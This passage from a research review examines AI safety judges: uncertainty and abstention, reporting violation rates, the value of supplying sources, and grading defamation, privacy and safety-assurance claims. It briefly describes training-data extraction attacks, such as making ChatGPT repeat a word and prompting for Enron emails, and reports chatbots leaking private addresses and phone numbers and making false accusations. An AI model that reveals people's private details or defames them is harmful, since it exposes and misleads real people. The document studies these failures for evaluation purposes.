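Most of these tests used trivia questions, preferences between responses, or sorting text into categories. The closest test on safety comes from Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, who combined seven safety benchmarks into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Hu ranked each model's verdicts by confidence and measured the error rate after sending the least confident half to people:

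| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

Confidence was useful for every model, but much more useful for some than others. After people had taken over half of OLMo's work, the model still got about a quarter of the rest wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes another approach, training a second model to predict when the moderating model will be wrong and sending those items to people.

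Hu didn't set a target error rate or report separate results for defamation or privacy. The benchmarks mostly cover harms that are visible in the wording, such as toxic language and dangerous requests, so confidence scores could work considerably worse for defamation than these figures suggest.

### Reporting a violation rate

Abstention also changes what a benchmark can report. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 responses, abstains on 150 and finds 34 violations among the other 850. Even if every verdict is right, the number of violations could be anywhere from 34 to 184, so the true rate lies between 3.4% and 18.4%. For *N* responses with *V* violations found and *U* undecided,

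*V*/*N* ≤ true rate ≤ (*V* + *U*)/*N*.

The width of this range is simply the share of responses that the judge left undecided.

Reporting 34 out of 850, or 4.0%, assumes that the undecided responses break the rules as often as the rest. This is unlikely, since the judge may abstain on accusations far more often than on recipes. Counting every undecided response as acceptable is worse, because a chatbot would then score better by making accusations that nobody can check.

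Checking a random sample of the undecided responses narrows the range. Suppose people can settle the facts behind 50 of the 150 and find that ten are violations. The best estimate is then that 30 of the 150 are violations, which gives an overall rate of 6.4%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is probably between about 5% and 8.5%.

The first range widens further if some verdicts are wrong. With α at 5%, up to 42 of the 850 accepted verdicts could be mistaken. The true rate could be as low as 0% if all 34 apparent violations are false alarms, or as high as 22.6% if the judge missed 42 more. A 5% error target is therefore too loose for measuring a violation rate of about 4%.

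Undecided responses can also make it impossible to rank two chatbots. If another chatbot has 60 violations and 20 undecided responses, its rate lies between 6% and 8%. That falls inside the first chatbot's range of 3.4% to 18.4%, so either one could be safer.

### Undecided responses in live use

A benchmark can publish a range when some responses are undecided, but a live service has to pass each one, block it or queue it for a person. The best choice depends on *p*, the chance that the response is a violation, and on how bad each mistake would be.

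Suppose wrongly blocking a response costs one unit, showing a violation costs three, and a human review costs 0.3, including the delay. Passing then costs 3*p* on average and blocking costs 1 − *p*. If the reviewer always reaches the right verdict, the expected costs are:

| Chance of a violation | Pass | Block | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

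Passing has the lowest expected loss at 2%, queuing at 20% and blocking at 80%. Hu makes a similar calculation to choose between moderation models. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful content but still had the lowest expected loss when such content was rare, because it raised few false alarms.

When a judge gives no verdict, the consequences of showing or blocking the response depend on the type of harm. Showing a password that may be real could be disastrous, while removing it usually does the user little harm. Blocking every undecided accusation would do more harm, because it would also hide true reports of corruption. If a response says a well is safe and the judge cannot tell whether it is, the service could remove that assurance and tell the user to have the water tested.

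Review queues also fill up quickly. A service that produces a million responses a day and leaves 1% undecided would send reviewers 10,000 a day. At five minutes each, those would take more than 800 hours to review. The service must also decide whether to show or withhold each response while it awaits review, and that temporary choice becomes final if the reviewer can't find the deciding fact either.

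## Whether a more capable judge still needs to be shown the facts

A judge that knew more would leave fewer responses undecided, so an operator with a long review queue might wait for next year's model. Supporters of waiting argue that training data already contains most textbook facts and that each generation of models recalls more of them. Opponents reply that even a more capable judge cannot recover a fact that was in neither its training data nor its prompt.

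Both claims can be true because they can apply to different facts. Experiments can show how many of the deciding facts a strong judge already has, and how well it uses the rest when someone supplies them.

### What strong judges already know

The case for relying on a judge's capability is strongest for general facts. A frontier model has already learned that mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas, so looking it up would only add work and the risk of reading an inaccurate page. Many false assurances of safety depend on equally well-documented facts about chemistry, drug doses or electrical hazards.

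Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, provide a rough measure of this knowledge by putting questions from four public datasets to 13 models. GPT-5's answer differed from the dataset's on 10% of 1,000 science questions and on 20% to 35% of questions in the other three sets, which ask more often about particular people, places and events. Some mismatches are only differences in wording, as when GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the dataset had "separationism".

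Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that knowing the answer also makes a model a better judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of the models acted as judges, choosing the correct response from a pair. The table shows their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected from guessing.

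| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer itself, and a correct reference more than made up the loss for most judges. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference first, its agreement on those questions fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Model-written references are risky in general. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that came with the 40 added questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

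These judges date from 2024, and a current model could answer many more of the questions. That supports relying on a more capable judge, but only for questions that training can teach it to answer.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured how much a judge gains from seeing the source by running each judge twice on the same items with the same instructions, once without the source and once with it. The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

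In the house-extension example, the assistant replied that its passages gave no cost. A judge that had not seen the passages found nothing wrong with this reply in three runs. When the same judge saw the passages, it flagged the reply and cited a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

One test used 300 answers that assistants had written from retrieved passages. People had marked the errors in the answers, and the judges had to quote the faulty text. The best judge that did not see the passages, Claude Opus 4.8, had an F1 of 0.217, while a mid-tier judge that saw them reached 0.336.

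Another test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it passes. A judge that flags everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Judges that did not see the document scored between 0.565 and 0.587, and those that did scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Showing a judge the document therefore added about 0.2, while switching judges without showing it changed the score by at most 0.022.

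This is good evidence that capability cannot make up for a missing source, but the choice of tasks made that result more likely. The labels record whether a claim agrees with a particular document, and a model can know a lot about building costs without knowing what is in three retrieved passages about them. The tests are therefore closer to grading unrecorded facts than to grading textbook chemistry, though none of them involved grading harms.

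Kumar and colleagues also recorded numerical predictions before running their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the criteria they had set. Most of the predictions derived from their theory failed, but the gap between blind and informed judges held up across several datasets and judges.

A judge can catch most errors without seeing the source and still wrongly flag many correct statements. On news summaries, a judge without the article caught 93% of the wrong sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones. A judge grading accusations without the facts might likewise flag most of the true ones, and an operator who looked only at how many false accusations it caught would think it was working well.

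### Which material helps

Giving a judge the wrong document can be worse than giving it none. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right source, they fell to 7.5. A judge grading defamation could easily raise similar false alarms if it received the court record of another person with the same name.

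The judge also needs very little of the right document. When it saw only the three sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, it kept 98% of the recall it had with the full text. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the researchers' target. Still, it suggests that a judge checking an accusation may need only a paragraph of a long court ruling, provided the search finds the right one.

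A correct reference answer is a good substitute for the source when a question has only one right answer, but a poor one when many answers are acceptable. Adding a human-written summary to the news article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge started flagging true sentences that the summary had left out.

Incomplete references cause a similar problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset labelled incorrect but human annotators judged true. Judges that had only the reference answers gave the 26 answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, grading against references wrongly passed five and wrongly failed 66. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker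 evidence that it is wrong. For example, a reference that lists one of a councillor's convictions doesn't show that a second one is invented.

### Supplying facts to safety judges

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on safety grading. Thirteen judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, classified user requests as safe or unsafe. One set contained 194 English requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, around when the judges' training data ends.

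A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. With the explanations, weaker judges such as Llama 70B performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But explanations did not consistently help on a set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, even though about half of them were designed to need local knowledge. The researchers think most judges already understood the local terms. Extra facts helped where the judge lacked them, as with the finance questions.

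Unrelated explanations did little harm, unlike the mismatched sources in Kumar and colleagues' test. A definition of an unrelated slang word is probably easier to ignore than a document that looks like evidence. The experiment is also limited as evidence about fact-dependent harms, because a judge can learn what a request means from an explanation of slang, but not whether an accusation is true.

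The judges adapted much less to changes in the definition of unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues changed that definition, the correct label changed for more than 15% of the multilingual requests, but the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts. An operator whose privacy rule is unusual, for example because it protects addresses that are already public, should test whether the judge applies it.

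### When the facts contradict the judge's training

Suppose a politician's fraud conviction was widely reported before a judge model's training ended, and an appeal court has since overturned it. A chatbot still calls the politician a convicted fraudster. The operator finds the appeal ruling and gives it to the judge model, which will reach the right verdict only if it follows the ruling over what it learned in training.

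Lee and colleagues tested this kind of conflict by deliberately changing reference answers. In one case, they replaced Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judges had instructions to grade against the reference, so they should have passed "Bing Russell" and failed "Shere Khan". The table shows accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

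| Judge | Trained to reason before answering | Original reference | Changed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B | No | 99.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | Yes | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | No | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | Yes | 99.0% | 85.2% |

Lee and colleagues' results support their conclusion that greater capacity does not fix the problem for models that don't reason first, but the conclusion is too broad for reasoning models. In the older Qwen 2.5 family, accuracy with changed references fell from 57.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 35.1% for the 72-billion-parameter model, perhaps because what larger models learned in training is harder to override. GPT-5's accuracy, however, barely declined, and the larger Qwen reasoning model did far better than its non-reasoning counterpart. The smaller reasoning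 model still did badly, so reasoning alone was not enough.

Asking an ordinary model to reason does not reliably fix the problem. GPT-4o's accuracy normally dropped by 48.7 points with random replacements on the science questions. It dropped by 66.2 points when the model was prompted to reason step by step, and by 34.1 points when it was prompted to rely only on the reference.

The judges also failed in different ways. GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched the changed reference. In the politician's case, that would mean flagging a chatbot for correctly reporting the successful appeal, a false unsafe. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted most of the matching answers, but it also passed 76% of the answers that agreed with the old reference, which would mean passing the outdated accusation, a false safe.

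Real news should cause judges fewer problems than the Bing Russell replacement did. GPT-4o scored 77.1% on the science questions when the replacement reference was wrong but plausible. Judges were more willing to accept a changed reference on subjects where the facts change quickly. They most resisted changes to long-settled facts, which is a concern when such a fact does change, as when a regulator withdraws a medicine that doctors have considered safe for decades.

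A judge that isn't given current facts can rely only on what it learned in training. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models without search on laws that had changed after their training ended. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, although many of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would get half of those right. Its legal reasoning was never correct. The models usually applied the old law confidently and seldom declined to answer. A judge with the same outdated knowledge would grade chatbots against the old law, so it would pass outdated answers and fail correct ones.

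A judge's knowledge cutoff can be hard for an operator to determine. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training, and that models can misstate their own cutoffs. In one case, a model gave health guidance based on older, less protective thresholds without indicating that they might be out of date. For voting deadlines, drug guidance and criminal convictions, retrieving a current source every time is safer than relying on the judge to detect when it needs one.

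### When a judge trusts an incomplete record

Newer judges can also rely too heavily on supplied material. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested four recent models on internet standards. Each answer cited a standard, and the judge had to decide whether a newer one had replaced it by a given date. The judge was given the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other.

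When the researchers added a correct record of which standards were still in force, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. They then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as current. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
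| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. When warned that the record was incomplete, the three larger commercial models regained most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also returned. Gemma regained at most five of the 13 catches it had lost.

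This small test covers one kind of error, but many records about people have similar gaps. For example, a database of convictions might omit a county court. A judge given the result "no conviction found" could then treat a true accusation as false, even if the same prompt includes a newspaper report of the trial. An operator should tell the judge which courts and years the database covers, and test whether the judge accounts for the gaps.

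### How the answer depends on the kind of fact

A frontier judge usually doesn't need to be shown general facts, except those that are new, have recently changed or belong to a narrow specialty. Operators can find many of these exceptions in advance and put them in the instructions, as physicians did for HealthBench.

A more capable judge still needs to be shown recorded facts, because even frontier models recall obscure facts incompletely. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests rarely documented knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 achieved complete recall in only 36% to 46% of cases. Complete recall is a strict measure, since a judge may need only one part of what a model failed to recall in full. But a local official's record is probably at least as obscure as much of what the test covers.

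A made-up example shows how capability and evidence compare. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 responses, of which 30% are violations, and the wording gives no clue which. The deciding fact is general for 200 responses, recorded for 400 and unrecorded for 400. A weaker judge knows 90% of the general facts and 20% of the recorded ones, while a stronger judge knows all of the general facts and 45% of the recorded ones. A search settles 90% of the recorded facts. Both judges use the facts they have correctly and pass everything else, so they are wrong on 30% of the responses whose facts they lack:

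| Judge | Errors on general facts | Errors on recorded facts | Errors on unrecorded facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, no search | 6 | 96 | 120 | 222 |
| Stronger, no search | 0 | 66 | 120 | 186 |
| Weaker, with search | 6 | 12 | 120 | 138 |
| Stronger, with search | 0 | 12 | 120 | 132 |

Here, giving the weaker judge a search tool prevents 84 errors, while replacing that judge with the stronger one prevents 36. Switching to the stronger judge would prevent more errors than adding search if most of the facts were general, or if the search rarely found the right record.

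If a fact is unrecorded, neither a stronger judge nor a search reduces the 120 errors. A stronger judge might be better at withholding a verdict when it lacks the fact, but someone would still have to find the fact, for example by testing a household's well.

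## Whether the deciding fact can be found at all

A search helps a judge only if a record of the deciding fact exists, the judge can access it, and the record is about the right person or thing. How often these conditions are met varies by harm, country and language. For example, a judge may be able to read about a head of state's trial in a newspaper archive, but the only record of a plumber's trial may be in files kept at the courthouse.

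### False claims about countries and public figures

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested how models and their safeguards handle false claims from around the world. They collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false, rewrote them as 440 requests for a news article, and replaced the names with placeholders. One template is for an article about two cases of Marburg virus in a country, and another is for an article about a politician ordering foreigners to leave within seven days. They filled the placeholders with names from 195 countries and translated the results into eight languages to create GlobalLies, a dataset of 669,280 requests.

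They ran three generations of Llama Guard on all of these requests. The table shows the share that each version flagged as unsafe in five of the languages:

| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 5.0% | 46.7% |
| Turkish | 0.2% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

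Khan and colleagues attribute the jump in the third version mainly to its new defamation category, and read it as growing sensitivity to misinformation. But the test contained no true claims, so a guard model that flagged every accusation would have scored 100%. The results don't show whether Llama Guard 3 also flags about 43% of true accusations in English, or far fewer. At 43%, its verdict wouldn't help distinguish true accusations from false ones, while at 5% it would be a useful detector. The first seems more likely, since the request about the politician and the foreigners is worded the same whichever politician it names.

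The low scores are also hard to interpret because many of the claims fall outside Llama Guard's categories. One example is the claim that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration. Llama Guard would have no label for this claim even if it could identify it as false. Even when the researchers gave another guard model, ShieldGemma, a broader written policy against "demonstrably false" claims, it flagged only 6% of the English requests and none of the Igbo ones.

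The labels are mostly sound. Fact-checkers had rejected the original claims, but nobody had checked most of the copies that named other countries. Two of the researchers searched for the facts behind 50 sampled requests and agreed that two of the 50 could be read as true.

Khan and colleagues then tested retrieval, adding 400 requests based on claims that the fact-checkers had confirmed. A language model turned each request into a search query, a search service returned five documents, and the model labelled the request "factual" or "non-factual". If the label was "non-factual", no article was written. This reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%, but it also blocked many of the true ones, nearly all of which the model had written without the search step.

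Khan and colleagues call this "over-skepticism", and their instructions to the model probably contributed to it. The model was to answer "factual" if the documents supported the claim and "non-factual" if they contradicted it. The instructions had no label for documents that did neither, so the model had to call an unconfirmed claim either "factual" or "non-factual".

Treating unconfirmed claims as false is likely to cause the most errors for places with fewer online records. Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States. For several other regions it was highest when the search was in the local language, and in Igbo it was low throughout. Suppose a search confirms 90% of the true claims about one country and 50% of those about another. The judge would wrongly flag 10% of the true claims about the first country and 50% about the second. A chatbot used mostly in the second country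 would then look far less honest than an equally accurate one used mostly in the first. Adding an "undecided" label would remove these false alarms, but the judge still couldn't decide half of the true claims about the second country.

### Why a search rarely finds that nothing is known

People write down what they know much more often than what nobody knows. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measured how this imbalance affects models that answer questions. Half of its 1,188 questions had no proper answer, because they concerned the future, assumed something false or left out necessary details. Giving nine models a search tool raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but they correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones less often, with the rate falling from 54.7% to 47.7%.

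For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents contained any sign that there was no answer. Models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when all the evidence indicated that there was no answer, but 16% to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support one. Similarly, a judge that looks up an accusation of bribery that nobody has investigated will find pages about the accused and about bribery, but probably none stating that the matter is unknown.

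Changing the instructions increased correct refusals more than changing the documents did. Prompts that encouraged models to consider declining raised correct refusals by 11.5 percentage points on average. Adding ten artificial documents per question, each indicating that the question had no answer, raised them by 3.6 points.

### Accusations against private people

Testers can avoid searching for the deciding fact by making up the accusation themselves. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, a family of open models, in 2026, its Swiss developers used a two-stage prompt to see whether the models would go along with a lawsuit that did not exist (Xu, Turki et al., 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*). They also asked for biographies of private people, looking for answers that would identify someone uniquely but get that person's life wrong. They ran both tests in English, German, French, Italian and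 Serbian.

The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. They refused to write most of the biographies, and the ones they wrote carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person. Results varied widely with the language and the name. Xu and colleagues consider the results better overall than those of other commonly used open models, but they give no rates, so a reader can't tell how much better.

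Like the Llama Guard test, the lawsuit test used only false claims, so a model that denied every lawsuit would pass it. Adding real lawsuits would show whether the model can tell true claims from false ones. But testers would then need the court records of private people, and a correct answer would repeat damaging facts about them.

Biographies are harder to grade than invented lawsuits because the tester has to know the person's life. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), a researcher compared a model-written memoir of her own life with her records. She ruled that its claims about her medical treatment were false, which hardly anyone else could have done. She acknowledges that people who audit their own lives may favour a version they like, so she fixed the grading rules before counting errors and noted the evidence for each verdict. A benchmark could extend this by recruiting volunteers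 who supply their records and agree to let testers ask chatbots about them. But it would measure how often a chatbot defames volunteers, who may be better documented than most people.

**Namesakes and merged identities.** A record can be accurate and still concern someone else. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls one version of this "entity conflation", when true facts about different parties are combined into a false statement about one of them. Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, give an earlier example. OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and attributed the crime to one of the victims of the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando. A judge that looked up the murder and the name separately would find good sources for both, and would catch the error only by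 checking the connection between them.

Shared names create the same risk when the judge searches. Suppose a chatbot writes that a plumber called Daniel Reed has a fraud conviction, and the judge finds a conviction for a Daniel Reed. If 40 men in the area have that name and nothing else links the record to the plumber, the chance that it is his is about one in 40. If the record gives an age that only the plumber and one other man share, the chance rises to one in two, which is still too low to support an accusation. The judge needs a detail that only one of them has, such as an address or a business name, but court reports often leave these out.

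**Events that nobody reported.** If someone claims that a man hit his brother at home one evening, a judge can refute it only indirectly, because nobody records the evenings when nothing happened. The judge can look for a fact that is incompatible with the claim, such as a hospital record showing that the brother was abroad that week. The judge can also check some claims against a complete register, such as a list of all current prisoners, but no register covers everyone who has ever lied or struck a relative.

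A chatbot sometimes makes its claim easier to check by naming a source. According to Bot Mutiny, James Keene's complaint alleges that Google's AI Overviews attributed the false statement about his life sentence to Wikipedia, and that the Wikipedia article did not contain it. A judge could check this by opening the version of the article from that day. If the statement was missing, the citation was wrong, though an accusation with an invented source can still be true.

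### Whether a leaked detail is real

A judge grading privacy harms has to distinguish real phone numbers and addresses from invented ones. Researchers who try to extract personal data from models face the same problem, and solving it has taken them a lot of work.

Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and selected 1,800 that seemed likely to contain memorised text. Four researchers split the selected samples between them and searched Google for exact matches. OpenAI then compared the samples with GPT-2's training data. The researchers confirmed memorised text in 604 samples. Of these, 32 contained contact details, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals. Since the researchers counted only confirmed matches, the study does not show how many of the phone numbers GPT-2 wrote were invented.

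Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, checked whether apparent personal information in ChatGPT's outputs came from its training data. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, which eventually made it produce other text, some of it copied from that data. They labelled 15,000 outputs for anything that looked like personal information. Because OpenAI's training data was secret, they looked the details up in a nine-terabyte collection of public web text. Of the outputs with apparent personal information, 85.8% contained details that appeared in this collection, which was 16.9% of all the outputs they labelled.

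Newer work on open models found a much lower share. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven models whose public training data includes emails from the energy company Enron. Given 5,000 prompts designed to elicit contact details, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) produced on average 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses. Only 27 (1.7%) matched an address in the Enron data. For phone numbers, 15 of 939 matched.

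The gap between 85.8% and 1.7% probably has several causes. The attack on ChatGPT made it copy training text, while the prompts for GPT-Neo could be completed with any plausible address. Nasr and colleagues also counted outputs, whereas Makhlouf and colleagues counted distinct strings. Makhlouf and colleagues checked only against Enron's addresses, so a real address from anywhere else counted as unmatched, which makes their figure a lower bound. Model size matters too. With a blank email header as the prompt, 0.3% of the addresses from their smallest model matched, compared with 7.5% from the largest, which has six billion parameters.

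A judge therefore can't rely on one general rate. If it flagged every address that GPT-Neo wrote, most of its flags could be false alarms, but if it passed them all, it would miss at least 27 real people's addresses in each run.

A match doesn't prove that the model memorised the detail, either. Many companies build email addresses from first and last names, so a model can guess one correctly. Some addresses are also so common that a model will produce them in almost any context. *Leak It* (2026) controls for this. The researchers took 500 training documents that contained an email address or phone number, gave Pythia-6.9B the text just before it, and sampled 32 continuations. They counted a leak only if the model reproduced the exact detail and did not also do so after unrelated text. By that standard, 16.6% of the documents leaked. For email addresses alone, the control reduced the share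 from 26.7% to 21.3%. Whether the model memorised or guessed an address matters to a developer who wants to fix the model, but a correct guess can harm the address's owner as much as a memorised copy.

### Checking a detail without exposing its owner

Confirming a private detail usually means searching for the person. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, describes how the technology site Futurism tested the chatbot Grok by asking it for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten. To confirm those addresses, someone had to find out where the people lived. An automated judge doing the same for thousands of responses would send names and addresses to a search company, and its logs would become a list of confirmed private details.

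Testers who ask a chatbot for their own details can check the answer themselves. The journalist Matt Novak asked several chatbots for his phone number, and one gave him the number of a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. Novak could tell at once that the number was not his, while a stranger would have had to call it to find out.

A judge that sees only the text may not notice that a phone number is personal. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), a user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number. The response named no individual, so it would have looked like ordinary customer service. Comparing the number with the company's published one would show that it was wrong, but not whose it was.

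Access to the training data solves part of the problem. A developer can search its own files for the number, much as OpenAI did for Carlini and colleagues, and need not tell anyone outside the company. A match shows that the number was in the data, but it may not show who owns it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) uses only passages with exactly one detected name, because when a passage named several people, a phone number could not be reliably matched to one of them. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) describes a dataset that takes each owner's name from the email address itself, so that "alice.smith" becomes Alice Smith, but this doesn't work for phone numbers.

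A match also gives little evidence of whether the detail is private, since much training data comes from public websites. But public details don't always stay public. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 reproduced text from pages that had since disappeared from the web.

The absence of a match is weak evidence too. A chatbot with a search tool can find an address that was never in its training data, and a model can guess a real one from a pattern. Outside graders also seldom have the training data. When Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 online, but the nine-terabyte dataset they had used as a substitute for the training data contained only 70.

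Developers can instead plant invented people in the training data and see whether the model reveals their details. This exposes no real person, and the tester can check every answer against the planted details. The test measures how readily a model leaks, but it can't show whether a particular number in a response is real.

### Chemical reactions, wells, wires and mushrooms

An assurance of safety often combines a general fact with a fact about one object. A search can usually settle the first but not the second:

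| Claim in the response | What a search can settle | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing bleach and ammonia is safe | The mixture gives off toxic gas | Nothing that matters |
| The mushroom you picked is safe to eat | Which species are poisonous | Which species this one is |
| The wire in your wall is dead | What voltage household wiring carries | Whether the power to this wire is off |
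| Your well water is safe to drink | How often nearby wells are contaminated | What is in this well today |

General facts are also the easiest to test in advance. Xu and colleagues asked the Apertus models questions that assumed a harmful piece of health advice was correct, and the models consistently warned users about it, except, again, in Serbian. A model may fail to recall a fact in another language even if the fact is in every English textbook. A judge grading Serbian responses could look up such facts in English, but that would not help it find information about a Serbian plumber's trial.

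For a particular object, the judge can still refute some claims. If a chatbot says that cooking makes any wild mushroom safe, the judge can flag it without seeing the mushroom, because the toxins in a death cap survive cooking. If the chatbot says that this mushroom is an edible species, a photograph may help, but death caps resemble some edible mushrooms. Whether the wire is live is even harder to check, because no photograph shows it and the answer changes whenever someone resets a breaker.

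If the judge knows only the regional rate, it has to weigh the two possible errors, as it does with accusations that look alike. Suppose 10% of the wells in a district are contaminated. Flagging every "your well is safe" is then better than flagging none if passing a false claim is more than nine times as bad as flagging a true one, which is plausible when the contaminant is arsenic.

The user can sometimes supply the missing fact. If someone reports that a laboratory found 25 milligrams of nitrate per litre in their well water, the judge can compare that with the World Health Organization's guideline of 50 and pass a response that calls the nitrate level safe. The judge should not pass a response that calls the water safe, because the well may contain bacteria that the laboratory did not test for.

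## Whether grading errors cancel out or pass into the models

A judge that cannot find the deciding fact will get some verdicts wrong, but an operator may not need every verdict to be right. A benchmark averages thousands of verdicts, a leaderboard only ranks models, and training draws on many examples. Supporters of noisy judges argue that errors largely cancel out in all three uses. Opponents reply that the errors follow patterns, so averaging doesn't remove them and models can learn them.

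The argument for noisy judges holds if the judge has the same error rates on every system. Suppose it flags 80% of violating responses and 8% of acceptable ones from any chatbot. If one chatbot's true violation rate is 4% and another's is 6%, the judge will flag 10.9% of the first one's responses and 12.3% of the second's. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4, but the order is right, and a large enough test will detect the difference. AILuminate's designers make a similar argument, that shared bias largely cancels in relative grades.

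A judge can get the overall violation rate right while misjudging many individual responses. If 50 of 1,000 responses are violations, and the judge misses 25 of them and wrongly flags 25 acceptable responses, it still reports the correct rate of 5%. Training on the same verdicts would reward the 25 missed violations and penalise the 25 acceptable responses. The amount of damage depends on what the misjudged responses have in common.

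### Four patterns in the errors

Judges tend to reject true claims about less familiar subjects. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested four open models as judges of short trivia answers. On a strict setting, the judges accepted 54% to 92% of correct answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but only 13% to 45% of those about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Ignorance explains only part of such wrongful rejections. On another set of trivia questions, one judge could itself answer 67% to 81% of the questions on which it had rejected a correct answer.

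A judge's own expectations may also lead it to reject correct answers. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge answers to factual questions without the questions, it flagged 20% of the correct answers. When they added the questions, it flagged 54%, perhaps because it then compared each answer with the one it expected. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may account for some of the increase.

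The opposite error is to accept a plausible falsehood, as the judge in the house-extension example did three times in a row. Even a simple falsehood can pass. On their ordinary setting, Yue and Vance's judges accepted 18% to 55% of the wrong answers, which were only a few words long.

There is less evidence that judges trust invented citations. The main example is the small Polish legal exam test, where GPT-4o gave nearly full marks for legal provisions even though the models had invented some of the articles they cited.

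The evidence that judges flag any statement about a named person is even weaker. Llama Guard 3 flagged many requests for false articles, but that test included no true claims, so it doesn't show whether the judge would flag those too. A direct test would give the judge true, harmless statements about named people and count how many it flags.

### Correcting a reported rate

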